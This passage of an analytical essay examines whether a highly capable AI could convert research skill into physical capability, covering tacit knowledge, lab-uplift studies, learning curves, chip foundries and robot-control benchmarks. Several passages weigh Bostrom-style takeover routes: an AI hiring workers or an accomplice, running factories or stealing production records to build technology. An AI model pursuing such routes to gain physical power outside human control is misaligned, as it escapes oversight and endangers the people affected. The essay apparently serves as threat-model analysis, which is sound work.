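*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. Ten people are too few to show whether ChatGPT helped, and experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck.

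While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A later text-based model seemed to solve this problem, but some volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Cameras, coaching and hired experts

An AI that could watch the work properly would depend much less on its helper's reports. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for a cleanroom at Harvard where researchers make microscopic devices. The user wears a headset that sends video to several AI models, which identify the step the user has reached, compare it with the written procedure and recordings of experts, and display advice. When a user set a machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds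 instead of 50 watts for 30, the system raised an alert. It recognised four types of serious error with an average accuracy of 96%.

Novices who had only the manual often failed to finish a procedure. Within a single session, novices with the headset etched and coated silicon wafers about as well as experienced users. These were small comparisons on standard procedures, and one of the researchers has co-founded several companies, including AIScientists. Even so, the comparisons show that some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has recorded it.

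Collins's later work helps to show how far recording could go by distinguishing between relational, bodily and collective tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that it matters. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, people could make all of it explicit with enough time and effort, though researchers often need weeks or months to get it out of an expert. Bodily knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, takes practice even after someone has explained it. Collective knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person (Taber 2013, reviewing Collins's 2010 book). An AI trained on a large share of what people have written might have absorbed much of this collective knowledge, but its helpers would still have to practise the bodily skills.

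The Harvard system also helped with new work, where there are no recordings of experts because nobody has built the device before. Experienced researchers used it to make a very thin, soft brain probe from a rubbery material that standard chip-making processes tend to damage. The system predicted that applying the top layer directly would dissolve the layer below, and suggested making the top layer separately. When that layer was hard to move into place, the system proposed another method. In a simpler task, it found the settings for a film of the right thickness after two measurements instead of 12.

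Cameras still can't record some of what people feel with their hands. Video would not have shown the loose screw on the sensor, although a screwdriver that measured torque might have recorded it. The AI would have to fit sensors to nearly everything or know in advance what to measure, which can be hard. The TEA laser builders, for example, did not suspect the transformer.

Coaching also has to suit the person doing the work. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted hands-free spoken help, with diagrams on a screen, and preferred an assistant that interrupted only to prevent critical errors. But volunteers at Los Alamos generally found the video and speech distracting and went back to text.

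It would often be easier for an AI to hire a welder than to put the welder's knowledge into words. Tacit knowledge would therefore not stop an AI that had money and willing staff, as long as people with the needed skill were available to hire. Hiring works less well for a new kind of device, because the closest experts have only built something similar and will need several attempts to learn the rest.

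### How far one pair of hands goes

Skill is only part of the problem, because one person has a limited number of working hours. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of building and testing. Each round involves *h* weeks of manual work for one person, shared among *p* helpers, followed by *w* weeks of waiting for deliveries and test results. Then:

physical time = *n*(*h*/*p* + *w*)

The earlier example of the speed-up from faster thinking was a project with 12 rounds of five weeks each. If each round consists of three weeks of manual work and two of waiting, one helper needs 60 weeks. The table compares this project with one for a larger device that takes a hundred times as much manual work. It also shows the effect of cutting the rounds to four through better planning.

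| Manual work per round | Helpers | 12 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1 | 60 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 36 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 30 | 25 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 300 weeks | 1 | 70 years | 23 years |
| 300 weeks | 100 | 60 weeks | 20 weeks |

A clever designer with one helper finishes the small device sooner than an ordinary designer with 30, which supports Bostrom's emphasis on the brain. The large device would still take one helper 23 years, even with excellent planning. The figures for large teams are optimistic because they assume that helpers divide the work perfectly and never get in each other's way.

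More helpers would not shorten the waiting, which can be long in biomedical research (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). If the wait in each round rose from two weeks to three months, four rounds would take more than a year, however many helpers there were.

One person can therefore be enough if the prototype doesn't take a team to assemble, its parts are on sale, the tests are short, and the design tolerates small errors. According to Collins, for example, anyone who had built the simplest version of the TEA laser before could build another in a few days. A person who hadn't would need help from someone who had, or from an AI that understood the laser better than its inventors did.

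One person can't build a jet engine or a chip factory, which take many specialists and large machines. Bostrom's accomplice would only have to build a first machine that could then build the rest. But the machines that now make advanced technology are far more complex than a TEA laser. The most advanced machines for printing chip patterns have around 100,000 parts and took decades to develop. For one accomplice to be enough, the AI would have to invent a machine that is simple enough for one person to build and versatile enough to replace equipment like that.

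## Can design be separated from manufacture?

A designer without a factory can order a product in quantity if a supplier has a process that can make it and has documented the process's limits. Many leading chip companies work this way, and an AI could too. If no existing process can make the product, someone has to develop one, and much of that work can only happen on a factory floor.

Fixes that work on a single prototype can be impractical in mass production. For the outdoor sensor, the technician filed one housing to fit a substitute connector and taped down one cable. Filing a hundred thousand housings at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, so the AI would have to redesign the part. Parts also vary, so a seal that fits one housing may leak in the next, and testing a single prototype would not reveal this.

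Boeing had a prototype of its B-17 bomber ready in 1935. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that the company built 134 aircraft, most of them closer to prototypes than to a standard product, before it delivered the first five of the production version in September 1941. Manufacturing problems weren't the only cause of the delay, since critics in Congress thought the bomber too large and too expensive.

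### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how costs changed as a factory built more aeroplanes of the same kind. Costs fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in a pattern that a simple formula fits well:

*C*ₙ = *C*₁*n*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *C*ₙ is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the usual figure for aircraft labour, a 20% fall per doubling. The fourth plane took 80% as much labour as the second, and the hundredth took 80% as much as the fiftieth. With that figure, 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32.

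| Unit | Cost compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 80% |
| 10th | 48% |
| 100th | 23% |
| 1,000th | 11% |
| 100,000th | 2.5% |

People often attach Wright's name to a slightly different version of the formula. In *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a guide from the US government's audit office (GAO), the same formula gives the average cost of all the units built so far. In this version, the first thousand aircraft cost an average of 11% of *C*₁ each, and the thousandth costs about 7%.

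A better design lowers the whole curve. If an AI halved *C*₁ by inventing a simpler sensor, the cost of each later unit would also halve, a saving that a factory normally achieves by increasing its total output nearly ninefold. The slope *b* is much harder to improve through design alone, because it depends partly on changes people make once production has started.

Wright, quoted by Mishina, gave several reasons for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes disrupted their work. The factory spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and better tools and standard procedures let it use less skilled labour. Not all of this is learning, since setup time per aircraft would fall even if nobody learned anything. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to describe his results as a learning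 curve.

### Learning or investment?

Economists in the 1950s knew that new machines alone could not explain economic growth. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which their models treated as arriving with time, according to Geanakoplos in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and proposed that people learn by producing things. He measured their experience by total past investment.

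One observation behind this idea came from the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. The works made no new investment for 15 years, yet output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*).

If costs fall over time because engineers keep thinking of improvements, an AI that thinks fast could come up with most of them early. But if costs fall because a factory keeps producing, the AI has to produce as well. Mishina suggests the name "learning by thinking" for models in which improvement depends on elapsed time.

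The best-known measurements come from the Second World War. The B-17s that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, or about 71 years of one person's work. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. By the usual calculation, the labour per aircraft fell 28% with each doubling of output. The price fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials made up most of the cost.

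But Boeing's monthly output had grown from five aircraft to more than 300 over the same period, and a large factory can divide work in ways a small one can't. When Boeing cut production, labour per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 hours in December 1944. Mishina therefore rejected accumulated output as the source of the gains.

The American yards that built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships had a similar history. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed their falling labour hours to learning. In 2001 Peter Thompson, using better records of the yards' equipment, found that Rapping had greatly overestimated the effect of learning and that most of the gain came from investment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) review the dispute in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* and add evidence from 152 monthly records of labour and the costs of more than 500 military products.

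The war suits this question because the armed forces ordered what they needed, whether or not the price had fallen. Output also rose and then dropped, which separates the effect of experience from that of time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across all their data, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the product and half to a time trend.

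These halves don't correspond neatly to doing and thinking. The time trend includes anything that improved independently of making the particular product, such as techniques from other industries. The experience half includes research that factories did because they were producing. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of chemical products that found costs followed experience most closely where the company had done research on the manufacturing process. An AI might do that research far better than the company's chemists, but it would need a running process to study.

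### What designers learn from factories

In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Dan Wang divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and process knowledge, the know-how of an experienced workforce. In a chip factory, process knowledge includes how to store the wafers, how to enter the cleanroom and how much current to use at each stage. Wang argues that a company with enough money can buy the tools, but that people who have the instructions without any experience of making chips will probably make them badly. Process knowledge is tacit knowledge like that of the laser builders, on an industrial scale.

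Wang thinks separating design from production usually makes this knowledge harder to maintain, because each generates information the other could use. His example is industrial robots, whose most advanced suppliers are in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. He attributes America's weak position to so much manufacturing leaving the country, since engineers who never see a production line have trouble designing machines for one.

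He also thinks the knowledge disappears when factories close. The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the shipbuilders forgot much less than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps nothing. But their yards were still building ships, so the finding is weak evidence about a factory whose staff have dispersed.

*Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* (Pisano and Shih, 2012) describes what companies lose when they treat manufacturing as only a cost. In one example, a biotechnology firm moved production to a contractor on the other side of the world, with almost no input from its own process scientists. The contractor was experienced and competent but had trouble increasing output. The resulting shortages hurt the firm's share price, and another company eventually bought the firm.

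The technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison suspects that manufacturing skills transfer so readily between industries that a country can't expect to win in drones without also winning in dishwashers. He says in *Manufacturing Matters* that he has no direct expertise. Solar panels fit his view, because Chinese makers benefit from sharing suppliers with Asia's electronics industry, as Pisano and Shih note. Chips fit it less well, because American firms lead in designing them while a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced ones.

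### Chip companies without factories

Nvidia designs processors used to train and run many of the leading AI models but owns no chip factory. Qualcomm, an example given by Pisano and Shih, doesn't own one either. Both send their designs to foundries, companies that manufacture chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

Chip design can be separated from manufacture because foundries give their customers design rules. These rules describe what a foundry's process can reliably make, such as how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one. The foundry also supplies mathematical models of its transistors, so that designers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it. Software checks the finished drawing against the rules, and the designer sends it to the foundry as a file. If the drawing obeys the rules, the designer can be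 fairly confident that the foundry can make the chip.

The chip industry is the best example for both sides. Wang is right that making chips takes an enormous amount of process knowledge, but Nvidia doesn't need that knowledge because TSMC has it. TSMC ran test wafers, measured what went wrong and turned the results into rules that an outsider can follow.

What the foundry knows also determines how many of the chips work. In a simple model, the share of good chips is

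*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of serious defects per unit area. Take a large chip of eight square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips work. With 0.5, only about 2% do. Designers can include spare circuits to rescue some faulty chips, but the same drawing could still be a profitable product at one factory and nearly worthless at another.

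### When a design can stand alone

Pisano and Shih use two properties of a manufacturing process to decide whether a company can safely separate design from manufacture. A process is *modular* if designers can specify the product fully without knowing how the factory will make it. It is *mature* if it has little room left for improvement, whatever its age.

| | Mature process | Process still changing fast |
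|---|---|---|
| Modular | Many kinds of chip | Dense flexible circuits |
| Not modular | Wine, high fashion | Drugs made by living cells |

In the top row, an outsider can design products and leave the manufacturing to another company. Flexible circuits, for example, have thousands of tiny holes that are difficult to make, but the manufacturer can improve its methods without involving the designer, because design rules specify the result.

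In the bottom row, it is much harder for a designer to work separately from the manufacturer. The way a tailor sews a seam can change how a garment hangs, and one luxury clothing company uses only local fabric suppliers because its designers talk to the suppliers' engineers almost constantly. The process for making drugs with living cells is changing quickly, and a small change in it can greatly alter the drug.

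A product can also move from the top row to the bottom. Boeing had long hired subcontractors around the world to develop and make large sections of its aluminium airliners. For the 787 it switched to carbon-fibre composites, and engineers could no longer fully predict from the old rules how stress would pass through the whole aircraft. The sections didn't fit together properly, Boeing had to redesign some of them, and the airliner entered service more than three years late. An AI that designed something outside a supplier's rules could make the same mistake and might not discover it until the parts arrived.

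In some fields, an AI could design a wide range of products for existing companies to make. Chip foundries will make almost any circuit that follows their design rules. DNA suppliers use much the same chemistry whatever the sequence. Companies with metal 3D printers can make many complicated shapes from a file, without a special mould for each.

A process may be modular for a sample but not for large quantities. A supplier can make a test sample of a new protein from its sequence alone, but making it by the kilogram may require new ways to grow the cells and purify the protein.

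Kevlar, the fibre in body armour, shows how much work can remain after an invention. DuPont's scientists discovered it in the 1960s, and the company then spent 15 years and $500 million developing a commercial process and learning how to weave the material. An AI could have done the thinking part of that work faster, but DuPont had to weave the fibre to learn how it behaved in a loom.

This is a problem for the derivation claim, because the inventions that would give an AI the greatest advantage are often furthest from anything a supplier already makes. Molecular assemblers are an extreme case. But a new arrangement of ordinary transistors can also be extremely valuable, and a clever weapon might need only parts already on sale.

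### Hardware that AI has designed

Recent projects fit this pattern. Quilter, a company in Los Angeles, used its AI to lay out the two circuit boards of a small Linux computer with 843 components. The work took less than a week, and the computer started up on the first attempt (Nijhawan, 2026). According to the trade magazine PCD&F, professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the job, and such projects often allow for three to five revisions. Quilter's engineers spent 38.5 hours on it, according to TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs*.

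That is an elevenfold saving in human labour, and avoiding even one revision also saves the wait for new boards. But the AI started from a finished circuit diagram, and VentureBeat notes that the boards followed an existing reference platform from the chip maker NXP. The project is strong evidence that AI can do skilled layout work within well-known rules, but much weaker evidence that it can invent a new kind of computer.

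LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has moved further away from standard products. Its software, Noyron, uses physics and engineering knowledge to turn a list of requirements into a design that can be manufactured. It generated two rocket engines, each with about two tons of thrust, without direct human design work. The company went from specification to firing both in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*.

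A rocket engine normally takes far longer than that, so good design software and metal printing can together save a lot of time. Much of the knowledge in Noyron came from people, though, and the company had tested several smaller engines in the previous 12 months. It told Sam Davies of TCT magazine that its kerosene engines now work the first time and that it was close to achieving this with methane, the fuel used in the two new engines.

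Other organisations supplied the manufacturing skill for an earlier LEAP 71 engine with a quarter of the thrust. Fraunhofer ILT (2025), a German laser research institute, says that the company Aconity3D printed the engine in one piece from a copper alloy. The institute then heat-treated it, and the University of Sheffield helped to prepare and test it. LEAP 71 needed no metalworkers of its own because its partners knew how this alloy behaves in a printer and a furnace.

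In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that a company in Shanghai had printed a larger LEAP 71 engine, about a metre tall and with ten times the thrust of the pair, and that it would first be fired later that year. Printing an engine of that size is an achievement, but it has to be fired to test whether it survives the heat.

AI agents have also begun to design whole chips. A paper in the reference list of *CHIA* (2026), a study of AI in hardware design, reports that an agent system called Design Conductor took 80 hours to design a chip for running language models. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), the system worked without human direction, starting from a research paper about a method of compressing data. These results are only designs, so they are weaker evidence than a computer that starts up or an engine that fires. The survey also warns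 that a design can pass every test in a limited set and still not do what its users intended. A foundry's rules would not catch that, because they only cover whether the factory can make the circuit.

### Could an AI learn from production data?

Many factories now record what happens on the line, so an AI without hands might still learn from the records. For example, at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, software tracked several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars over a year, and could even read the torque that a particular wrench applied to a bolt.

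Defects at the plant fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and little of the improvement seems to have depended on particular workers. A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent a week watching the first shift, and they produced slightly fewer defects than it did from the beginning. Absences also had little effect on defects. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge lay in the plant's equipment and organisation.

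This is encouraging for the prospect of AI managers. A fifth of the workstations accounted for more than 80% of the defects, a pattern an AI could find in minutes. The most serious defects also declined fastest, which suggests that people at the plant were choosing what to fix. GPT-5 did something similar in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, where it lowered the cost of producing a protein by studying results, without doing any of the physical work.

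However, the plant learned only while it was making cars. Levitt and colleagues separated the effect of output from that of time and found that time alone brought no improvement. The plant also had to repeat much of the learning for each new model. The second model shared its basic structure with the first, but its defect rate started high and took four weeks to fall to the first model's level.

Defects followed a learning curve with *b* close to 0.3, so they halved with every tenfold increase in total output. The plant had built roughly 10,000 cars by the time it reached 20 defects per car. An AI that learned as much from one car as the plant learned from ten would reach that level after about 1,000. That would avoid about 9,000 badly made cars, but somebody would still have to build the first 1,000 and change the line each time the AI found a fault.

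The AI would also need access to the data. Pisano and Shih observe that copying a rival's product is generally much easier than working out a secret manufacturing process, which is why some companies keep production at home. An ordinary customer of a foundry gets the design rules and the finished chips but sees little of how the chips are made. To learn from production, an AI would have to run the factory, work closely with its owner or steal the records. Stolen records would be of limited use without similar machines to adjust.

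## Could research give an AI physical skill of its own?

To adjust the machines in a factory, an AI needs hands or robots that can do the same work. Robot arms strong and precise enough for much of this work have existed for decades, but most still lack a program that can detect an unfamiliar jam or a slightly bent part and compute how the arm should move. Writing that program is a research problem, and much of the work happens on a computer. If a superhuman researcher could solve it, an AI would gain physical skill by thinking, and the derivation claim would hold at least for robot control.

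By the end of 2026, general-purpose AI models could write code that completed most of a large set of unfamiliar robot tasks in simulation. They worked far more slowly than people and still had trouble with real objects.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People find seeing and moving easier than intelligence tests or draughts, so the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

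Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes how computers advanced faster at reasoning than at handling objects. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year students. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level, but the robots available to move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

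Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are bad at it and a computer can catch up with them quickly. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement.

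He expected faster computers to close much of the gap. He thought the first general-purpose robots would need a billion operations per second, and that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion. A single high-end graphics card now exceeds the larger figure. But the robots he expected to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals by about 2010 did not arrive, so something besides computing power must have been missing. He was more accurate in predicting that robots in the 2020s would rehearse a task in simulation before doing it. Simulation is now a common way to train robots.

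The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers ignore such tasks because they find them uninteresting. The tasks they do discuss are mostly easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, and this selection alone creates the appearance of a paradox. He adds that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects.

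Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox can't predict when a breakthrough will come. It still describes 2026 fairly well, since AI proved famous conjectures before it could reliably handle cloth. Moravec's explanation of the paradox also fits the derivation claim better than other explanations do. If movement is hard because the skill is old, intricate and unconscious, the obstacle is mainly software, and overcoming it takes more research skill.

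### Scarce data, contact and touch

Other explanations involve things an AI would have to get from the physical world. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compares the training data for robots and chatbots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video combined with the motor commands behind each movement, and the largest collection reported was about one year long. At that rate, he calculates, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

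Collections have grown since then. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained on 14,618 hours of robot operation, or about 20 months. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model learned partly from 100,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view. That is about 11 years, and Goldberg's figure is still nearly 9,000 times larger.

More data helps. A sevenfold increase in robot data raised the *Open-HumanWAM* model's success rate on 50 simulated tasks it had not practised from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it by only another 2.5 percentage points.

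However, a better method can replace some of the data. The model in *Zero-WAM* (2026) learns a task from a video of a person doing it. On seven unfamiliar tasks in simulation, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 17% and 11% for two rival models. GR00T 2 averaged 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. People learn to fold a shirt from very few examples, so there is no reason to think these methods are close to the limit. A superhuman researcher could probably remove most of the data shortage, though the robot might still need someone to show it a new task a few times.

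Simulation could supply the rest if it were accurate. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. A grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Simulators have improved too. Docca reports that researchers now use them to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, and that newer software can model cloth. An AI could presumably write better simulators. But it couldn't determine how slippery a particular worn bearing is by reasoning alone. It would have to measure the bearing or train a controller that copes with a wide range of bearings. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a test of the second approach, in which researchers varied the physics during training. The controller succeeded in 55% of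 attempts with object positions, appearances and physics absent from its training, about as often as under familiar conditions. The test was also simulated, so it doesn't show that the range of physics used in training covered real-world conditions.

Touch is probably the hardest obstacle to remove by research alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are wasting their money by trying to teach robots manual skill with videos of hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

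More generally, Brooks argues that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers had already worked out how to capture sounds and pictures in a form that preserves what people need. Nobody has done the same for touch. Robot hands are also limited. Factories still mostly use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups, because hands with jointed fingers have been too fragile for industry. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

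An AI could design a better fingertip and a better way to record what the fingertip feels. Somebody would then have to make the fingertip, use it until it wears out, and collect the recordings. Like any new device, it would need prototypes and rounds of testing, though a fingertip is smaller and quicker to test than a jet engine.

### From cognitive work to physical work

The economic researcher Damon Binder thinks these obstacles are minor. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that an AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively easy to build. His forecast of very fast industrial growth depends on this claim.

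Binder uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such an AI could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, so it would have to be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Binder says these skills would let it operate machinery as soon as it had actuators.

This is close to being true by definition. People already drive mining trucks and submersibles remotely, so an AI that couldn't do this could not do every remote job. For the same reason, the argument hardly applies to an AI that excels only at research. An engineer can think about a turbine blade for an hour, but someone who feels a glass slipping has to react in a fraction of a second. An AI might therefore have Bostrom's technology research superpower and still fall short of AGI in Binder's sense. It would have to use its research skill to build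 the fast controller it lacked.

Binder's evidence about hardware is stronger. Industrial robot arms have been more precise and powerful than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In each case the machine was good enough once a skilled person controlled it. He adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

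The hook is a good counterexample to Brooks, and so, in a way, is the numbed woman, who did eventually light her match. Crude hands and little feeling make many jobs slower but not impossible. But the comparison with robots isn't quite fair, because people who teach humanoid robots by remote control often get less information than the hook's wearer or the woman. The wearer feels the pull of the cable through the shoulder, and the woman could still feel forces in her muscles. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists the problems with teaching robots this way, including no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, and precision of about one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, but not for fitting a small connector. Surgical robots are far more precise, but also far more expensive.

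Cost is the last step in Binder's argument. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, since the robot would need to work 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But it assumes that the robot works as fast as the person and that electricity, repairs and computing cost nothing. At a tenth of human speed, the robot would take 14 months to pay for itself, which would still make it an attractive investment. Hardware prices also support his argument. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says that a capable pair of robot arms can cost as little as $2,000 and that the company's control software, from $3 an hour, can run two-armed robots it was not trained on.

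### Changing the job to suit the robot

Binder also argues that production requires dexterity today only because people designed it around human hands. A power drill doesn't need a trigger if it is bolted to a robot arm. Brooks, who disagrees with him about much else, gives a good example. Companies that ship goods have moved to soft packages partly because robots with suction cups can grab them quickly.

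Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, builds machines that sort packages in warehouses. They combine learned control with ordinary engineering, and they have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps. In that time they also gathered 22 years of robot data, because many machines worked at once. To close the data gap, Goldberg recommends putting specialised robots to work and using the data they record to teach them related skills.

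Research skill can replace a good deal of dexterity. In the outdoor sensor example, the technician felt the lid screw going slack. An AI that expected robots to assemble the sensor could design a lid that snaps shut instead. This approach works well on an assembly line, where the same parts arrive in the same position all day. It is much less useful for repairs, because a burst pipe behind a cabinet is hard to reach and wasn't installed with robots in mind.

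### Claude and the robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small experiment on how far a general-purpose model can get with an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, had access to Anthropic's model Claude, and the other four worked without it.

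The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest method because of false information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Claude's help didn't prevent ordinary mistakes. The team with Claude told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

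An experiment with two teams on one day can't establish much. The sequel is more informative because it tested a model without a human team. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the same programming tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to do the tasks alone.

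Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics in between, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress. The gain is therefore some of the best evidence that cognitive skill carries over to robots. But Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards home, but it couldn't correct the push as the ball rolled off course. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this with a little practice, so the robot was physically capable of it. A colleague with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it automatically. Opus 4.7 therefore lacked the skill to control the robot well, which research might supply.

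### Writing and training controllers

Language models can control robots by writing programs, by choosing each movement themselves or by training a smaller and faster model to do so. *CaP-X* (March 2026) tested 12 models on writing control programs. They did well when people supplied ready-made functions, and worse as the researchers took these away. By October, Claude Opus 5 no longer needed such functions for simple tasks. In *OpenRUA* (2026), it worked through a robot's ordinary software and succeeded in 99% of attempts on a related benchmark. It succeeded in 28% of attempts at unfamiliar jobs with several steps in simulated kitchens, which are closer to housework.

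The largest test, *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It used AI agents to recreate in a physics simulator the scenes from videos of real robots at work. It kept 500 tasks for testing, such as opening drawers, folding cloth and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model received an instruction and camera images, wrote code to move the robot, and got a single attempt. A hidden program then checked the result.

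OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 85.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 76.8%. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, scored 54.6%, so the newer one failed less than a third as often. No open-source model scored above 10%. About 80% of the leading models' failures came after the robot had touched the object, as Goldberg and Brooks would expect. The simulator also paused whenever a model was thinking, so the tests didn't measure whether the models could react fast enough to handle a real glass.

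*Gym-Anything for Robotics* shows how much that pause matters. When Claude Opus 5.5 steered two simulated arms step by step, it needed about 29 minutes to take the lid off a gift box or get a block out of it, which would take a person a few seconds. But the researchers had leading models write programs for the same tasks, using exact information about where everything was, and these programs succeeded from 97% of 2,048 starting positions. The researchers then trained a small model on 1,000 of the successful runs to do the tasks using only three camera views and readings of the arms' own positions. It succeeded as often as Opus 5.5, a little over half the time, and took about two minutes.

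This is a small-scale example of the derivation claim. A slow AI model used its intelligence to produce a faster controller, and no person demonstrated the movements. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) also supports the approach. Across four tasks, controllers that learned from a mixture of human and AI demonstrations did as well overall as controllers that learned from the same number of demonstrations from humans alone.

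Real robots have been harder. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, let three coding agents run their own experiments on real two-armed robots. People first helped the agents to build a way of resetting each scene and judging success. The agents then read the literature, changed the training code and tried again without help. They reached a 99% success rate on jobs such as putting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie. Success allowed for eight retries, and a controller that succeeded on only about 40% of single tries would reach 99% that way if the tries were independent. (They weren't, because the robot could learn from seeing its last failure.)

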